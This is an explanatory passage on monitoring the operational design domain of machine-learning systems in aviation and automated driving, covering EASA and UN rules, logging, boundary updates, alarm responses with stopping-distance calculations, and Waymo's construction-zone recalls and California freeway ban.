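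In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that assessors ask an applicant what the limits of the intended domain are, which uses should be ruled out, whether the validation covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", and how the organisation will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. EASA also states that if an approved organisation relies on an AI-based tool in a safety-related activity without independently checking the output, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A team that uses a vision model to label its test images would therefore have to check the labels or qualify the model.

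The Concept Paper is not binding, and EASA describes its objectives as a first usable set. But according to EASA's AI roadmap, certification projects already apply the concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules do not cover. *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), likewise explains that it is needed because the current specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning.

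The proposed Issue 03, which EASA published on June 3, 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or EASA expects no human to be present. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposal's opening chapters, explains that the proposal relies heavily on the domain because engineers cannot trace a network's output back to a written rule. Evidence that the output arose inside the declared domain serves as a substitute. The essay also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service only to gather data. This would suit a domain monitor, because engineers could count its false alarms on real flights before any alarm has an effect. Applicants who cite EXP-05 should check its number and wording against the final Issue 03.

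EASA is developing binding rules separately. On November 10, 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the notice as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. 120magl reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the framework to individual fields such as airworthiness and air traffic management. According to 120magl, the specifications exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning during operation.

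### Road vehicles and the safety case

ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even when no part is broken, such as a camera failing to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), the standard calls for developers to define the ODD, detect when the system has left it and trigger a safe fallback. Two of its central aims are to find unknown dangerous scenarios and to reduce the risk from known ones. Tests with unseen kinds of corruption serve the first aim, and tests at graded levels of fog serve the second.

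UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard leaves developers to choose their own pass criteria, which they have to justify. Developers also define safety performance indicators, measurements that would reveal in service that a claim in the safety case was false.

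A claim for the runway detector might be that the system does not use the detector's answers in fog. The specification defines fog, the tests measure the share of foggy images that the monitor rejects, with its uncertainty interval, and a software review shows that rejected images never reach the position calculation. A suitable indicator is the share of landings on which the airport's weather station reported fog and the monitor raised no alarm. Because the station's report does not depend on the monitor's score, this indicator can reveal failures that the monitor cannot detect.

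The published results would not support this claim, because the image-statistics monitor accepts 60% of the images with mild fog and no other monitor in the experiment measures the weather. The safety case would have to either require a weather sensor or forbid using the detector unless the airport reports clear conditions.

The evidence applies only to the combination of versions tested. If engineers retrain the network, they have to measure safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost again. The file for the assessor should therefore list the versions of the model, monitor, threshold, calibration records and test data, and state the false-exclusion budget and the reason for choosing it.

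### What to log

EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data. The operator uses it to check that day-to-day operation is safe. The company that applied for approval uses it to find deviations from expected behaviour, including input drift from the original ODD assumptions. Accident investigators use it to reconstruct what happened, and on an aircraft this requires memory that survives a crash. One recording system may serve several of these uses.

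For routine monitoring, the record should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation. It should also include the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, where possible, before it. Recording should start automatically when the AI system starts, or earlier. EASA also expects the data to support trend analysis over longer periods.

Trends can reveal a problem before any single input leaves the domain. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a weld-inspection model from the research programme Confiance.ai. Experts specified that a piece may appear up to 5 mm from its usual place in the image. If a worn clamp let the average displacement grow from 1 mm to 4 mm, every image would still pass the range check, but a monthly plot would show the displacement approaching the limit.

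Storage limits what engineers can keep. A camera that delivers ten uncompressed colour images of 1280 × 960 pixels a second produces about 133 GB an hour. Logging the scores of all frames but saving images only around alarms takes less space, but it leaves no images of false acceptances, the monitor's most dangerous errors, because they cause no alarm.

The system should therefore also save a random sample of accepted images. Saving one in 1,000 gives 36 images an hour, or 3,600 in 100 hours. After people have labelled them, engineers can estimate the error rate among accepted answers and compare it with the test result. The system should also log images whose answers disagree with an independent source, such as a position from the airport's landing system, but engineers must analyse these separately because they are not a random sample.

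### Changing the boundary as data accumulate

New records can show that a domain is larger than the developers first knew. Christensen and colleagues see it as an advantage of building the boundary from data that it can be updated. An assessor can reproduce every version from its records, but the boundary can still be wrong, and a single careless update can do a lot of damage.

In the earlier shuttle example, the lone record at 20 km/h supported a band only 0.1 km/h wide at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose 20 km/h is the highest permitted speed, and the shuttle once rolls downhill at 21 km/h. If nobody removes that record, the next update makes it an anchor. The records at 20 and 21 km/h then each have a neighbour 1 km/h away, so both get wide kernels, and the accepted band widens to 19.01–21.99 km/h.

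The error can then grow with each update. The monitor now permits 22 km/h, so the shuttle eventually drives at that speed and the log gains a record of it. If that record becomes an anchor, the boundary moves to 23.04 km/h. Each round adds about 1 km/h without triggering an alarm. Only records of proven good performance should become anchors, and the monitor's acceptance of a record does not prove that the shuttle performed well.

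Written limits prevent the domain from gradually expanding in this way. If the specification sets a limit of 20 km/h, the system should accept a condition only if it passes both the kernel test and the range check. Engineers can then let the data narrow the domain automatically but require a change to the specification, with test evidence, before the domain expands past a limit.

An update can also shift the boundary in regions without new data. In the example, the extra record at 21 km/h moves the upper edge of the slower band from 13.94 to 13.99 km/h, because every kernel's formula depends on the number of anchors. This shift is tiny, but engineers should compare the old and new boundaries over the whole parameter space. They need evidence that the system works in any newly accepted conditions, and they should check how much the newly rejected conditions reduce its availability.

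To remove an unsafe condition from the domain, engineers have to delete its record and add the condition to the list of known outside points. Suppose an investigation finds that the original shuttle resonates dangerously at 12 km/h, and engineers only delete that anchor. The rebuilt boundary still gives 12 km/h an affinity of 0.91, because the anchors at 11 and 13 km/h are so close. Adding 12 km/h to the list makes the tool shrink the kernels around it. Engineers should keep the list permanently and apply it to every later version.

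Contradictions are likely as the log grows, because one team will record a condition as acceptable when another has listed it as forbidden. Christensen and colleagues leave such conflicts to the data-management process, where the tool's list of merged records can help engineers trace a disputed record. Deleting the older record would be a poor rule, because the conflict may result from a missing parameter.

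After engineers rebuild the monitor, the old threshold no longer has its stated error rate, so they have to recalibrate it on held-out records and repeat the tests. They should do this offline and issue the result as a numbered release. If the monitor changed its own boundary during operation, the assessor's evidence would apply only to an earlier version.

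## Responding to an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the driverless-taxi company Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20, 2026. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

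Engineers should decide before deployment how to respond to an alarm. Hodge and colleagues include this in an update strategy, which defines what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the cause.

### How much time an alarm leaves

A vehicle that has to stop covers a distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time from the first sign of a problem until the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) tells fully automated vehicles to aim for at most 4 m/s² when they stop because they cannot continue, except after a severe failure. The table uses that value and a detection delay of 0.66 seconds, which Cai and Koutsoukos measured in their braking simulation. The other times are invented.

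| Step | Time | Distance at 30 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing (one camera frame) | 0.10 s | 0.8 m | 2.8 m |
| Detection delay | 0.66 s | 5.5 m | 18.3 m |
| Decision | 0.20 s | 1.7 m | 5.6 m |
| Brakes take hold | 0.30 s | 2.5 m | 8.3 m |
| Braking | 2.1 s or 6.9 s | 8.7 m | 96.5 m |
| Total | 3.3 s or 8.2 s | 19.2 m | 131.5 m |

If the monitor can detect fog only once the car is in it, a car travelling at 100 km/h ends up about 131 m outside its domain. If the edge is a line on a map, the car can measure its distance to the line and needs no statistical detection, so at the same speed it can stop in time if it reacts 113 m before the edge. If the sensors can recognise a fog bank from 80 m away, the car can stop before reaching it only if it is driving at about 75 km/h or less, given the delays in the table.

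The condition that triggers the alarm can also increase the stopping distance. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², braking from 100 km/h takes 386 m. Engineers therefore have to calculate the stopping budget for conditions outside the domain, where they have the least data.

An aircraft can't stop during its approach. At an approach speed of 70 m/s, an alarm at the outer limit of the runway detector's landing cone comes 79 seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway, which is enough time to switch to another landing aid or break off the approach. An alarm at the inner limit comes two seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway.

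### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to discard the current answer and wait for the next one. This works if the system can manage without it for a while. Suppose the landing aircraft uses inertial sensors to carry its last good position forward, its velocity estimate is off by 0.5 m/s, and the landing can tolerate 2 m of additional error. It can then bridge four seconds, or 40 frames at ten frames a second. In the runway experiment, the three monitors together rejected 41% of the clean images. If such rejections are scattered, 40 in a row will practically never happen. In strong fog, the image statistics alone rejected 95%, and 40 in a row would occur after about 14 seconds on average, even if the frames were independent. The system therefore also needs a limit on consecutive rejections, after which it does something else. (A bank's assistant has an easier time, because it can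 decline an off-task request and wait.)

Slowing down helps when the hazard grows with speed. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter and gives the monitor more frames per metre travelled. But slowing down does not make deep water passable, and a slow car on a freeway endangers the traffic behind it.

Another option is to switch to a simpler, verified controller. In the Simplex pattern, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module can hand control to a simple one. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe starting from it. In each control cycle, the decision module checks whether the system would still be in a recoverable state after one more cycle, whatever the complex controller commanded. If not, the simple controller takes over. For a vehicle approaching the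 edge of its domain, the recoverable states are those in which the distance to the edge is at least v·t + v²/(2a), where t now covers only the delay in switching and braking.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, applies this idea under the name "run-time assurance". A safety monitor supervises a function that is too complex to verify by conventional means, and a switch passes control to a recovery function when necessary. Engineers can then focus on verifying the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

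The pattern has two weak points when the complex part is a perception network. The decision module needs the system's true state from a source other than the network it supervises. The simple controller also has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm, so a backup that steers by the same camera is no help in fog. Engineers should make the condition for switching back stricter than the one for switching away, for instance by requiring an affinity of 0.8 after an alarm at 0.5. Otherwise, a system near the boundary may switch back and forth several times a second.

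Handing over to a person takes much longer. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars with a driver, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself, except in emergencies. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 m in ten seconds, which brings the total distance needed to 409 m. If the need for a handover is known in advance, for example at the end of a motorway, the car must alert the driver early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds.

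Fully automated vehicles in the EU cannot hand control to a driver while moving, because the European Commission allows them to switch between automated and manual driving only at a standstill. A remote operator may request a stop or confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, but may not drive the vehicle.

That leaves a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition. The EU regulation defines this condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle has to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and signal its intention to others. It may leave only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. A shuttle that stops because of fog may have to wait for hours, so it needs to stop somewhere suited to a long wait, such as a lay-by rather than a traffic lane.

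### Graded warnings

A continuous score allows milder responses before a stop. The EU regulation's definition of a "control strategy" includes temporary speed limits and remote intervention as well as minimal risk manoeuvres. However, a warning is useful only if it comes early enough. In the earlier shuttle example, the warning came at an affinity of 0.8 and the alarm at 0.5. If the shuttle gains 1 km/h every second, the warning comes less than half a second before the alarm, which is too little time for most of these responses.

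When a sensor measures the condition directly, engineers can base the warning on the time left before the limit:

time to exit = (limit − current value) / rate of change

The landing-site drone has a height limit of 50 m. At 45 m, it will reach the limit in five seconds if it is climbing at 1 m/s, but in one second if it is climbing at 5 m/s. A fixed warning at 45 m would be the same in both cases.

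A falling affinity indicates that there are fewer records of similar operation, but it does not measure danger. The shuttle's affinity at 15 km/h is only 0.035, although it may well operate safely at that speed, while speeding past a school can score close to 1 if the shuttle does it habitually. The scale also differs between systems. An affinity of 0.9 raises no concern for the shuttle but would trigger an alarm at the calibrated threshold for VerticalCAS.

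To grade warnings by risk, engineers have to measure how often the system fails under different conditions. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) uses failure probabilities from testing in a Bayesian graphical model to make warnings during operation more accurate. As a much simplified example, suppose a detector missed 3% of pedestrians in light rain and 12% in heavy rain during testing, and the rain sensor's reading makes light rain 70% likely and heavy rain 30% likely. The expected miss rate is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.7%. The urgency of the response should also depend on the consequences of a miss, which are much worse at 50 km/h beside a school than at walking pace in an empty yard.

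### When a false alarm causes the accident

Stopping has its own risks. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes at 4 m/s² after a false alarm, and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. That driver has to brake at about 4.7 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is possible on a dry road but not on ice.

Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on how many alarms are real. Suppose that stopping in a freeway lane causes a crash once in 10,000 stops, that pulling onto the shoulder causes one in 100,000, and that continuing outside the domain causes one in 100. Stopping in the lane then prevents more crashes than it causes only if more than 1% of alarms are real, and pulling over does so only if more than 0.1% are. About 0.2% of alarms were real in the earlier calculation with rare exits. At that rate, stopping in the lane would cause five times as many crashes as it prevented,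 while pulling over would still be worthwhile. A gentler response therefore lets engineers use a more sensitive monitor, even though it raises more false alarms.

Many cars in a fleet can also raise alarms at once, for example when they meet the same fog. If 300 cars stop and ask for help, and ten remote operators need three minutes for each car, the last car waits 90 minutes. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo cars stopping at intersections during a power outage. A car stopped at an intersection for any reason can block cross traffic and emergency vehicles.

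People who receive many false alarms learn to ignore alarms. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If 0.2% of a monitor's alarms were real, an operator who responded this way would ignore nearly all of them, including the real ones. Showing the reason for each alarm, such as "roll 12°, limit 10°", helps because the operator can check it, which isn't possible with a novelty score alone.

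*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds a rule to EU law for one kind of false alarm in automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. If the car appears to leave its operational design domain, for example because of a brief positioning error, but then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue at once instead of stopping permanently. This is reasonable in a car park, where a brief wait for confirmation does little harm, but a car at 100 km/h would travel 28 m during each second of waiting.

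### What road-vehicle rules require

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on predefined routes and in automated parking. It requires the driving system to recognise the ODD boundaries set by the manufacturer, to detect and respond when a condition no longer holds, and to anticipate exits. The conditions it must recognise include rain and snow, fog, time of day, light, road markings, the type of road and, where applicable, the geographical area. When the vehicle reaches a boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn any operator.

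The requirement to anticipate exits matters most in practice, because a vehicle that reacts only at the boundary will stop beyond it. But the regulation's requirements for ODD boundaries set no maximum for detection delay or the share of missed exits. The manufacturer has to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and show that the vehicle meets them. The system also has to record the time and position of each minimal risk manoeuvre and, as appropriate, the reason for it. Manufacturers can use these records to find unnecessary stops.

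*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) criticises this approach. ODDs limit where the vehicles may drive, but he concludes that the approval process never resolves the remaining uncertainty. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the road, with the public as subjects of the experiment. Some of this seems unavoidable, since no test can cover every condition, but it makes reporting from vehicles in service much more important.

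In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation for vehicle approval. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notification dated July 30, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the parties do so.

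Both texts rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, likewise notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation sets no single performance limit. *Activities for 2026 and beyond* (2026), by ADS IWG, the working group behind the texts, lists a standard taxonomy for describing ODDs and rules for remote assistance among the topics that the first versions do not address. Without a standard taxonomy, two manufacturers may describe the same fog limit in different terms.

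When a vehicle cannot continue, the UN texts require it to reach a "mitigated risk condition" (MRC), and manufacturers have to report failures to reach it when necessary. *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body SAE, points out that the draft UN text required no report if the vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way there. A car that stopped in the fast lane would therefore count as having reached the condition. Manufacturers who want to know whether their fallback is safe should record these cases anyway.

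### Waymo's cars in construction zones

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways effective November 11, 2026, after three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly driven into zones with workers and equipment. The DMV also cited a Waymo car that appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic.

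Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions, Paoletto reports. The company temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance, and said it was working with the DMV and other officials to resume service. It plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem with a software update completed less than five months before the November incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 driving systems and updated their software in June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better,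 give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made remote assistance more available and improved its handling of planned closures.

These events may not have been failures to recognise an exit from the ODD, and neither the DMV's statement nor the recall report describes them that way. EU Regulation 2022/1426, for instance, lists road works among the events that a driving system may have to handle inside its ODD. If Waymo's ODD included construction zones, its cars failed at a task within their domain, and even a perfect domain monitor would have raised no alarm.

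According to the recall report, the driving system in the May events failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The report does not specify which cause applied to which car. Better detection would address only the first cause. In the second, a car may have detected the cones and still driven between them, much as the car at the flooded road detected the water and drove on. Slowing down "when in doubt" also depends on detection, because the car must first detect signs of a possible construction zone. For planned closures, an up-to-date schedule would be more reliable than the camera, since the car could avoid the closed lanes before it detected any cones.

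The DMV's order replaced these judgements with a rule that is easy to check, because a map shows which roads are freeways. The restriction stays in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that until then, trips between San Francisco and Silicon Valley must use surface streets where the service is still available, and the app warns passengers of longer journeys.
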